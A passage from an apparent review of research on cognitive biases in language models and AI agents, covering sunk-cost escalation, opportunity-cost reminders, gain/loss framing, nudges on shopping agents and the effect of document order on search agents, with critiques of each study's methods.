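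The paper's overall figure of 26% support for escalation is not much use either, because half of the trials concern a successful division, where reinvesting isn't escalation of commitment. On any of these readings, though, o4-mini supported reinvesting in a failing division at most 12.6% of the time.

### Two copies of the same model

The third study had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages before dividing the $20 million. In all 500 trials, the earlier investment had gone badly and responsibility for it was high. The copies escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one was the vice president and the other only an adviser, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they were equals who had to decide jointly.

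Agreement between copies of a model can't explain this result on its own. Copies share the same training and read the same facts, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. But if one copy opens by favouring the failing division with probability *p* and the other always goes along with it, the pair escalates with probability *p*, exactly as often as the first copy would alone. To reach 99.2%, the opening message would have to favour the failing division almost every time. Yet when o4-mini decided alone about its own failed investment, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

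Either the prompt for equals changed the copies' initial allocations, or the copies persuaded each other during the discussion. Recording each copy's private allocation before the first message would show which. Pairing o4-mini with a different model would show how much the result depends on the two being copies.

The scoring may also be part of the explanation. Barkett and colleagues report dollar amounts for the single investor but an escalation rate for the pairs, and they give no cut-off for what counts as escalation. Their column for the average share given to consumer products repeats the escalation rates, 0.462 and 0.992. Those would average about 0.73, but the overall share they report is 0.487. The pairs tended to put most of the money in one division, with an average gap of $12.7 million between the two, so if the analysis sometimes misidentified the failing division, a sensible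 decision would look like severe escalation.

The study also didn't test pairs that had good results, had inherited an investment, or had no earlier investment. Taken at face value, it shows that telling two copies of a model they are equals greatly changes their decision, but it can't show that they were responding to money already spent.

### An executive with a stake in the failing division

The largest effect for a single model comes from Barkett and colleagues' fourth study, in which o4-mini played a vice president of finance who had championed one research division for over two decades. That division was in decline, and a competing one was gaining momentum. The character's stock options depended on the declining division, and the character faced a damaged reputation, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's college fees. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division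 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of the 2,000 trials.

Those trials provide less information than one would expect from their number, because many gave identical answers. At least a quarter of the answers must have been exactly 64.61%, since that was both the lower quartile and the median, and at least another quarter exactly 83.60%, which was both the upper quartile and the maximum. The narrow confidence interval, from about 68.5% to 69.4%, describes how o4-mini responds to this one story.

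Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, but there is no particular reason to think 50% is the rational answer. A better comparison would be with an executive who has the same stakes but no history with the division, because the stakes are themselves reasons to fund it. Suppose that supporting the declining division costs the company $5 million in lost profit but makes the executive's options worth $300,000 more. A selfish executive would support it even if they had started the job yesterday, because of a conflict of interest unrelated to past spending. The divorce and the college fees make the $300,000 more tempting.

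Only the two decades of support are in the past, and even they matter partly because backing down could damage the character's future reputation. The prompt also steered the model towards these concerns. Barkett and colleagues describe it as asking the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation management and long-term professional identity.

### Was the model playing a character?

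A model given a character to play may predict what that person would do, much as a novelist can write about an executive who pours money into a doomed division without thinking it a good investment. If so, the 68.95% reflects o4-mini's prediction of how a proud executive with money troubles would behave, and is weak evidence of the advice it would give a company. The extra details in the fourth study seem to make that behavior easy to guess. When the same model played an ordinary executive, it gave its own failing division only 23% of the money.

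However, the ordinary executive was a character too, one whose job was at risk. Bose also gave a model agreeable and disagreeable personalities, and neither produced a sunk-cost effect. A role therefore seems to produce the effect only when it comes with stakes or a strong attachment.

That is still consistent with the role-play explanation, because a model that imitates people well should play different people differently. But the results would look the same if o4-mini were pursuing the payoffs the prompt assigned to it, without imitating anyone. Barkett and colleagues' four studies can't distinguish between imitating a character and pursuing that character's interests, and neither is the same as misjudging the investment.

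Two changes to the prompt would help explain why o4-mini gave the declining division about 69% of the money. One is to give the stock options, the divorce and the other personal details to a newly hired vice president. If the allocation stays near 69%, the long history with the division was not the cause. The other is to keep the whole story but ask which allocation would be best for the company's shareholders. If o4-mini then gave the division less, it could evidently judge the investment well enough and had been speaking or acting for the character. If it still gave the division 69%, its judgment of the investment would be in doubt.

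If a company lets a model allocate a budget in character, the money goes to the failing division whatever the reason. The reason still matters for the remedy, since a developer can rewrite the role, and for how far the result applies. Few companies would include a divorce in the role they give their budgeting software, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call the scenario extreme. Companies are much more likely to use a milder prompt, such as one that casts the model as the manager who launched a project and will be judged by its success. Their studies don't show how much attachment it takes to change the decision.

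### Holding on over many choices

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also used a game that gives a model many chances to stop, where a single case gives only one. Other researchers had designed the game to study how long people stick with a goal. The player fills a net with crabs, fish or octopuses. Each turn offers a different amount of each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, but taking another kind throws away the earlier catch. Every full net earns a point. The amounts on offer drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net often earns more points.

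Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 40 crabs. If crabs come 10 at a time and octopuses 30 at a time, filling the net with crabs takes six more turns, while starting again with octopuses takes four, so the player should switch. If the net already held 80 crabs, the player should stay, because finishing would take only two turns. The crabs already caught matter only because they reduce the number of turns left.

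Molinaro and colleagues calculated an indifference point for each player, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. Perfect play gives 0, and a positive number means that the player holds on too long. They ran each model 40 times and compared the results with those of people who had played the original game:

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Took the best alternative when switching |
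|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Gemini and Qwen held on too long by about as much as people did. GPT-5 held on even longer, but lost only about two nets compared with people as a result. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, gave up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals too rarely for Molinaro and colleagues to estimate its indifference point. It switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30.

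The game is better evidence of excessive persistence than the story about the executive. The only scoring reason to hold on is the number of turns still needed to fill the net, and the calculation includes that number. But a player can hold on too long for reasons unrelated to past effort.

The main experiment in the same study gives a reason to doubt that past spending influenced Claude's choices in the fishing game. Players chose which potion to brew and learned the recipes by trial and error, with no penalty for switching potions. Claude still repeated its previous choice 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts worked. People repeated theirs 54% of the time. Claude may have been repeating itself in the fishing game too, because each new prompt contained its earlier choices and a model trained to continue text may continue that pattern.

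GPT-5 may have miscalculated when to switch, since the calculation requires comparing several possible futures and Molinaro and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning effort, at least in the main experiment. Gemini may resemble people because it was trained on the human data, which were public.

A fairer test of past effort would start some conversations with a half-full net and no record of how it was filled. A model that holds on too long because it miscalculates should still do so without the record, while one that responds to its own earlier choices should hold on longer only when it can see them. Work on search agents suggests that the content of a history matters more than who produced it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that a record of dead-end work made eight of nine models less likely to change strategy, with no detectable difference based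 on whether the work was described as the agent's own or someone else's.

### Why short cases show so little

Many of the short cases make the answer almost obvious. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b, but the test cases stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. Staw's task is less explicit, though its financial figures also clearly favor one division. When one option is so clearly better, past spending can influence a model without changing its answer.

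Jev, the model that returns probabilities, gives an idea of how much such a case can hide. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question and an edited version, and it rejected the investment in all 2,000 answers. Yet on the original question, adding the past spending raised the probability that Jev gave to investing from 1% to about 6.5%. Expressed as odds, that is

(0.065 ÷ 0.935) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6.9

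As an illustration, if past spending multiplied the odds of investing by 6.9 in an evenly balanced decision, the probability of investing would rise from 50% to about 87%. The multiplier may well differ when the decision is closer, and some of the increase may not come from sunk costs, because the aircraft question also changes what the remaining money would buy. Still, a model that passes an easy case every time can be susceptible to sunk costs in a harder one.

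Roles, partners and long histories might therefore produce larger effects because they make the choice between continuing and stopping closer, so that a modest influence from past spending could change the answer. They might also favour continuing regardless of past spending, through the character's stock options or a model's habit of repeating its last choice. Removing only the past spending would distinguish these explanations, because the model would continue just as often if the stock options or the habit were responsible.

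## Does pointing out what else the money could buy change the choice?

Reminding people that they could spend the money on something else makes them somewhat less willing to buy, or steers them towards a cheaper product. No published study appears to have tested such a reminder on a language model. The closest experiments change the stated reason for a purchase, or describe a choice as gains in one prompt and losses in another. Many models change their answers considerably in these experiments.

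### What the reminder does to people

Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, trace the idea to a stereo shop where one of them had spent nearly an hour unable to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer and a $700 Sony. The salesman asked him whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs, and the researcher bought the Sony almost at once.

The researchers then tried a blander reminder. They asked 150 students to imagine finding a DVD they had long wanted on sale for $14.99. When the alternative was simply not to buy it, 75% chose the DVD. When the alternative was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases, 55% did. In further experiments people chose between a cheaper and a more expensive product:

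| Products | What the researchers added | Chose the cheaper one without it | Chose the cheaper one with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPods at $299 and $399 | "leaving you $100 in cash" | 37% | 73% |
| Mugs at $3.99 and $10, bought with real money | A note that $6.01 would be left to spend on something else | 40% | 60% |
| Stereos at $700 and $1,000 | "leaving you $300" | 59% | 82% |
| Mobile phones $20 apart | An earlier task: list things you would like to buy for about $20 | 30% | 47% |

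(The iPod figures leave out the roughly half of participants in each version who wanted neither.)

Frederick and colleagues also tested whether the reminder works only by drawing attention to the price difference. They gave a third group the stereo choice with the words "Spend $300 more" beside the expensive stereo. Only 51% of that group chose the cheaper one, so repeating the difference was not enough. One flaw is that the reminder version, as printed, also lists the two stereos in the opposite order.

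Thinking harder about the choice didn't make the reminder unnecessary either. In another stereo experiment, some participants had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing, and the reminder affected them about as much as everyone else. This was because few of them thought of other purchases on their own. Only 13% of those who didn't get the reminder listed other things they could buy, compared with 30% of those who did.

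Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with 12,093 participants. On average, the reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the option it favoured by 1.48, or by 1.34 without the 2009 experiments, which were clear outliers. An effect that size would lower purchases of the DVD from 75% to about 69%, instead of 55%. Except for those involving the mugs, these choices were hypothetical.

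It is also unclear how often the reminder improves a decision. Frederick and colleagues point out that people rarely regret buying the better product, but add that perhaps people should. The reminder's effect also depends on which use of the money it names. Suggesting a weekend in Des Moines made the $300 reminder much less effective. Bundling the cheaper stereo with a $300 video recorder made that stereo more attractive than when the $300 went unmentioned. Yet the bundle is a worse deal than the cheaper stereo alone, because a buyer who keeps the $300 can spend it on the recorder or anything else.

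### How to test it on a model

Broad collections of tests seem to leave out opportunity-cost reminders. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) lists tests of sunk costs and mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source), and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) lists tests of sunk costs and gain/loss framing, but neither lists a test of these reminders.

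The experiment would be easy to run. Suppose a user has $1,000 and asks a shopping assistant to choose between a $700 phone and a $1,000 phone with a better camera. The prompts would be identical except for one sentence:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Neutral | Both phones come in black and charge through USB-C. |
| Price difference | The $1,000 phone costs $300 more than the other. |
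| Reminder | The $700 phone would leave $300 for other purchases. |
| Named use | The $700 phone would leave $300 for a holiday. |

All the added sentences have nine words. The main result would be

reminder effect = share choosing the $700 phone with the reminder − share choosing it with the neutral sentence

Comparing the neutral version with the plain one shows whether simply adding a sentence changes the answer. Comparing the reminder with the price-difference version shows whether mentioning other purchases has an effect beyond repeating the $300.

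The experimenter would need to test both orders of the phones, several wordings of each sentence and a range of products. The products should split the model's choices fairly evenly in the plain version. An effect as large as in the later human experiments would raise a share of 50% to about 57%. Detecting that reliably would take about 730 answers per version, before allowing for differences between wordings.

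Another problem is that a user who mentions other purchases may be hinting that she wants to save money. Frederick and colleagues' phone experiment suggests a way to avoid this. The user could first ask for gift ideas at around $300, then later in the conversation ask about the phones without connecting the two requests.

Researchers could also count how often the model brings up other uses for the money unprompted. A model trained on enough economics textbooks might do so every time, and the reminder would then have little effect. Or it might define opportunity cost when asked but still compare only the cameras when choosing.

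### Treats and necessities

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* is the closest study of ordinary shopping. Its roughly 140,000 questions each offer a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife or an electric toothbrush. An opening sentence makes the purchase sound either pleasurable or practical by describing why the user is shopping, what sort of web page they are on, how they will pay, whether they have earned a treat, or what they are focusing on.

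All 12 models chose the premium product more often when a sentence described the purchase as pleasurable than when it described it as practical. Calling the purchase a treat instead of an ordinary one raised premium choices the most, by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised them the least, by 36%. Without any such sentence, the models' choices were much closer to those they made for pleasurable purchases, so most of the gap comes from practical sentences weakening a default preference for premium products. A reminder of what else the money could buy might have a similar effect.

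In both versions, the sentence "Any unspent amount remains mine" follows the payment sentence. This is nearly an opportunity-cost reminder, so comparing the two versions can't show the effect of adding one.

The researchers borrow their explanation from a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues. A shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is by comparing it with past ones. The category then determines how much price and quality matter, and the shopper buys the premium product if

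weight on quality × difference in quality > weight on price × difference in price

Suppose a fancy jam costs $4 more than a plain one and scores 20 points higher for quality. A shopper who thinks of jam as a staple might value each point at 15 cents, which makes the fancy jam worth only $3 extra. A shopper who thinks of jam as a luxury might value each point at 25 cents, or $5 in total, and buy the fancy one.

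On this account, a sentence about the purchase matters only if it changes the product's category. A tape measure is practical even for someone who has earned a treat, and watercolour paints are a pleasure even for someone replacing an old set. Other products could fit either category, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* found the largest effects for these. Perhaps choices about the rest were simply too lopsided to move. But the effects were also largest where the model had been least certain without an opening sentence. The researchers measured those effects in log odds, which largely avoids that problem.

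Examples placed earlier in the prompt also affected the choice. The models chose the premium product in 49% of neutral questions when the eight shopping questions before them all described practical purchases, and in 74% when all eight described pleasurable ones.

The evidence for the second half of the theory was much weaker. Treating a purchase as a pleasure should lead a model to give less weight to price and more to quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes. The categories help predict which choices will change, but the models don't seem to be reweighing price and quality, as the theory says people do.

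### The same gamble as a gain or a loss

Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably weaken the effect of a purchase's purpose, and strengthened it in two of four Qwen 3 models. For gambles, the type of model mattered a great deal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were largely insensitive to gain/loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat were highly sensitive to it, more so than people.

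Training for mathematical reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, but its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. This may also be why reasoning helped here and not with shopping, since a model can calculate a gamble's average payoff but not how much a stranger would enjoy a better knife.

The measure of framing needs some care, however:

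frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

P is the share of answers in which the model chooses a given option in each version. The formula gives a higher score when the model switches options between versions, which implies that the loss version turned each possible gain into a loss of the same size. If the two versions only reworded the same outcomes, a consistent model would choose the same option in both.

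Someone who cares only about the average payoff prefers a 70% chance of $100, worth $70 on average, to a sure $60. In the mirrored version, the same person accepts a sure loss of $60 over a 70% chance of losing $100, because the gamble would lose $70 on average. Switching from the gamble to the sure amount earns a perfect score, but so does the opposite switch, from a sure gain to a risky loss, which is the classic human pattern. A cautious person who picks the sure amount both times gets the lowest possible score, even though disliking risk in both cases is consistent.

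A conversational model's low score could reflect either sensitivity to framing or steady caution. This ambiguity hardly matters for the leading reasoning models, because their choices closely matched those of someone maximising the average payoff. The human score is also hard to compare with a model's, because it pools people who disagree. If people split evenly in the loss version, their score can't fall below 0.5, whereas a model that always gives the same answer can score 0.

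The keep-or-return product descriptions that swayed GPT-4o are a cleaner test of gain/loss framing, because they only reword one fact.

### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, used a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die if too few others choose B. One prompt opened with the guarantee that choosing A means survival. The other stated that everyone survives if more than half choose B, and that those who chose B die if more than half choose A.

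| Model family | Chose B when the prompt guaranteed survival for A | Chose B when the prompt mentioned everyone surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Llama | 5 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Qwen | 5 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Gemini | 0 of 55 | 37 of 55 |
| GPT | 2 of 99 | 67 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| GLM | 7 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Grok | 14 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Overall, B's share rose from 9% to 73%. Only Grok's change was small enough to be due to chance. The sample is more limited than the totals suggest, because each model answered each prompt only five times and each wording had only one version. The model counts in the appendix also don't match the results. The appendix lists 14 DeepSeek models, which should have produced 70 answers per prompt, but the results include only 30.

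Wang and Zhang show that the two prompts lead to the same outcomes, except in an exact tie, which the second prompt doesn't cover. But the second prompt never states that people who choose A are safe, so the model has to infer this while being told to answer with a single letter. Some of the shift may therefore occur because the model fails to make that inference.

A careful voter might also change their answer because the safety of B depends on what other voters do, and those voters are presumably reading the same prompt. If talk of everyone surviving makes them more likely to choose B, then B really is safer. A private gamble with the same two wordings would remove this complication.

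### When is a changed answer a mistake?

A model can reasonably change its answer if the new wording adds information about the user's goals or circumstances, or about the likely outcomes. Someone who describes a knife as a treat probably wants a nicer knife, and someone who asks for a replacement "without overpaying" has stated a preference about price. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the model recommended saving about 10 percentage points less when prompts mentioned financial hardship, which makes sense for people who need the money now.

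Irrelevant pictures, by contrast, can change a model's choice without giving it a good reason to. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images that had nothing to do with an investment's returns. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good, so a better estimate of the odds can't have justified the change.

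Opinions are harder to judge because an opinion in the prompt may not be the user's. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that opinions merely present in the context raised the probability of the option they favored by about 8 to 33 percentage points, depending on the topic. Reminding the models to be objective reduced these effects by only about 2 to 6 points.

Choosing a somewhat better knife with a gift card than with money from a bank account can be sensible. The card's unspent balance may be good only at one shop, while money in the bank can pay for anything, so spending the card has a lower opportunity cost. A cash birthday present would better test whether the source of the money affects the choice, because cash can also pay for anything.

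The phone experiment could describe two different users to test whether an opportunity-cost reminder improves the model's advice or merely persuades it. One user is saving for a holiday and takes few photographs, while the other has plenty of savings and photographs birds every weekend. If the reminder moves the model towards the $700 phone only for the first user, it has probably improved the advice. If it moves the recommendation equally for both, it is merely persuading the model to favour the cheaper phone.

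## Are models more easily steered when they act as agents?

Models are often more easily steered when they act as agents, though part of the difference comes from the tasks. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching, opening pages and clicking, before it chooses. In several studies of agents, a badge or a document's position changed choices by tens of percentage points. But few experiments test the same model on the same decision with and without actions, and the two that come closest have conflicting results.

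There are good reasons to expect agents to be easier to steer. A model that answers a question usually has all the relevant text in its prompt, but an agent sees only what it looks up, so a cue that changes its first search can also change the evidence behind its final answer. An agent must also decide when to stop looking, and some choices take effect unless it intervenes, such as a pre-ticked box on a website.

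### Choosing when each look costs points

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that psychologists had designed to study nudges in people. A table lists baskets that hold different quantities of several prizes. The player can't see the quantities and pays to uncover them one at a time, usually at two points each, before choosing a basket. The payoff is

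points = sum over prizes of (value × quantity in the basket) − cost of looking

Picking a basket at random earns about 150 points.

| Nudge | Behaviour measured | People | Models that differed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game offers a default basket | Accepting it | 88% | 94% to 100% (seven models) |
| The game suggests a random extra basket after a first choice | Switching to it | 25% | 42% to 77% for many, but 7% for o3 Mini and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
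| The game makes one prize cheaper to look at, though another is worth more | Looking there first | 57% | 83% to 100% (eight models) |

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures.

Accepting the default was usually a good strategy in this game, because the default was the basket with the most prizes in total and accepting it saved the points spent on looking. When the game offered a default, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, and people earned 175. GPT-4o Mini, which always accepted the default, averaged only 143 when there wasn't one. Automatic acceptance would be a bad strategy in a shop that preselects whatever has the highest profit margin.

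The suggestions also had some value. The game picked the basket at random but revealed its most plentiful prize without deducting points. In an example from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, the suggested basket holds eight of a prize worth 19 points each. Those eight alone are worth 152 points, about as much as an entire basket picked at random.

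The third nudge isn't strictly a framing device, because it changes how many points the player loses by looking at a prize. Suppose the best prize is worth 16 points and looking at it takes away three, while another is worth 13 and looking at it takes away one. The player learns almost as much by looking at the second prize.

The models' use of information is stronger evidence of poor judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely looked at anything before choosing, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns. In another version, the game revealed six quantities for free. People earned 163 points when all six were chosen at random and 175 when the researchers chose three to be as useful as possible, but GPT-4o Mini earned between about 130 and 138 in both cases.

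More reasoning helped in some cases but not others. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all accepted it less often than people did, which isn't clearly an improvement when the default is usually good. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to start with the cheaper but less valuable prize, but it made Gemini more likely to do so. In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning as with minimal, and about 100 times as much with medium.

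### Shopping on a website

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* introduces ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people made 50 choices each between the same products. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being the one chosen:

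| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Carries a cue | Carries a cue, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| o4 Mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

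The cue was one of ten added sentences, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. The most effective was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount and a good reason to choose a product.

Most of the agents seem to have compared products by rating first, then by price, then by cue. When the researchers matched the ratings, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 to 93 points. GPT-5's response to cues quadrupled when neither ratings nor prices could settle the choice. A cue that breaks ties does much less harm than one that leads an agent to choose a worse product, but the two can't be distinguished by choice rates alone. In the price-equivalent audit, a 2% price difference canceled a nearly unanimous preference.

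The comparison with people also exaggerates the gap. If half of a group always buys the cheaper product and the other half always buys the more expensive one, the average effect of price is zero, even though price determines every choice. A model's preferences don't cancel out this way because all its trials come from the same model. Llama's 93-point result also came from pairs with matched ratings, which people never saw. But no difference in taste could justify GPT-4.1 Nano's 89-point preference for whichever page it viewed first.

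*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents clicking through an online grocery shop. The agents chose one of two products in each of six categories. The study nudged each product equally often, so an agent that ignored the nudges would choose the nudged product half the time. The agents chose a preselected product 92% of the time when they didn't reason and 86% when they reasoned at length. They chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category 96% and 98% of the time, respectively.

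The satisfaction label is evidence of quality, so reasoning could easily strengthen its effect. A preselected box is very weak evidence of quality, but its product stays selected if the agent does nothing, so some of the 92% may reflect agents skipping the selection step more than preferring the product.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied a product's place on the page. They showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a choice model in which a product's score includes

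*a* × (1 if it is in the top row, otherwise 0) − *b* × ln(price)

and a higher score means a better chance of being picked. A move to the top row adds *a*, which cancels out a price increase by a factor of exp(*a* ÷ *b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, that is exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or about 2.1, so a product in the top row could cost twice as much and sell equally well. The factor was 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

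GPT-4.1 favoured products in the leftmost column, Claude those in the two middle columns and Gemini those on the right-hand side. A shopper might sensibly take a high position as a sign of popularity, but that wouldn't explain these preferences for different columns. One update to Gemini also reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. In more than a quarter of trials, GPT-4o overlooked a 1% discount on one of several otherwise identical products.

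These models saw a single screenshot and made a single choice, so they hardly acted as agents. Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues gave them the products as a plain text list, so the effects do not depend on using a web page.

### Is it a mistake to follow the ratings?

o4 Mini's 81-point preference for higher-rated products looks extreme beside the 5 points for people, but its size doesn't make it a bias. If a higher rating makes a product even slightly more likely to be the better one, and the agent knows nothing else that matters, it should choose the higher-rated product every time. That would be an effect of 100 points. In the main ABxLab trials the user had stated no preferences, and an agent can't try the products itself, so other buyers' opinions are a sensible place to start.

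The ABxLab paper objects that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective quality, citing a 2016 study of online reviews. This is a reason for an agent to give ratings less weight relative to price, but not to ignore them when it has no other information.

The price that some agents would pay for a better rating is harder to defend. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would accept a 67% higher price for an extra 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 a price about a third higher, and Gemini 2.5 Flash a price about a quarter higher. GPT-4.1 would therefore be as likely to choose a $30 lamp rated 4.5 as an otherwise identical $50 lamp rated 4.6. Few users would want to pay $20 more for that difference, since a few new reviews could erase it.

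Agents change their priorities when a user states different ones, as they should, but they can overcorrect. In ABxLab, telling the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the cues. When told that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed the cue almost every time and paid little attention to rating or price, even though someone who trusts experts still cares what a product costs.

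### Which document comes first

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* comes closest to comparing a model that searches with one that only answers. It tested ten models in 1,000 worlds, which were invented so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each world has 19 to 29 very short documents. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow.

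The agent could take three actions, each time either searching or opening a document. The first page of results always contained one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and one irrelevant document. The researchers varied only which name came first. In a separate version without searching, the prompt included all five relevant documents in full.

| Model | More wrong answers when the misleading document came first: searching (points) | Same, with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose while searching |
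|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

(Fable 5 gave many empty responses, and depending on what those would have been, its effect could lie anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points.)

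Part of the difference between the two versions comes from the task's design. With all the evidence supplied, Ashdown leads by three documents to two. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has one for each name and no actions left, so the best answer is that the sources conflict. The agents that chose a name anyway may have let the order break the tie. That is still a framing effect, but it might shrink if they could keep searching. The researchers warn that the two versions differ in more than the searching. A test with only the two conflicting documents in the prompt and no search tool would show how much of the effect comes from acting.

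The models also differed in how much they had read when they gave the wrong name. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document naming the right person in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those. It gave the wrong name in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol usually read both accounts. It opened the document naming the right person in 193 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

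The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In two earlier versions of the experiment, which had slightly different rules for the search tool, the effect was positive for every model. But for Opus 5 it was 7 points in one version and 36 in the other.

A user's guess can also steer the search. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points for six of nine models, while the other three (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss. GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion, and its searches found evidence for the correct answer in 21% of trials instead of 76%. When the prompt already contains all the evidence, a wrong guess can't affect which evidence the model receives.

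The researchers call the effect of document order anchoring, though it involves no number. The effect also can't show the partial movement that an anchoring index measures, because nothing lies partway between Ines Ashdown and Maren Morrow. The first document is also real evidence about the question, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. In both effects a starting point gets too much weight, but this doesn't hold for all agents. In ABxLab, most models favoured the product they viewed second when the ratings were equal.

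A closer equivalent would give the agent two documents with different attendance figures for the symposium, say 200 and 600. If the agent's estimate fell between them but nearer to whichever it read first, the order would be producing something like the original anchoring effect.

### Staying with a dead end

Past spending mostly had little effect on models in written business cases, but agents can keep following an unproductive line of search. In the sunk-cost part of the same search study, answering each question required a chain of four documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. The researchers gave the agent an invented record of ten unproductive searches about the event's organising committee and asked it to continue. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive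 route.

Any long record might reduce switching simply by cluttering the prompt. The researchers therefore wrote a neutral history for comparison, with ten searches in the same format and of nearly the same length, but about unrelated documents. This splits the total drop in two:

total drop = (no history − neutral history) + (neutral history − dead-end history)

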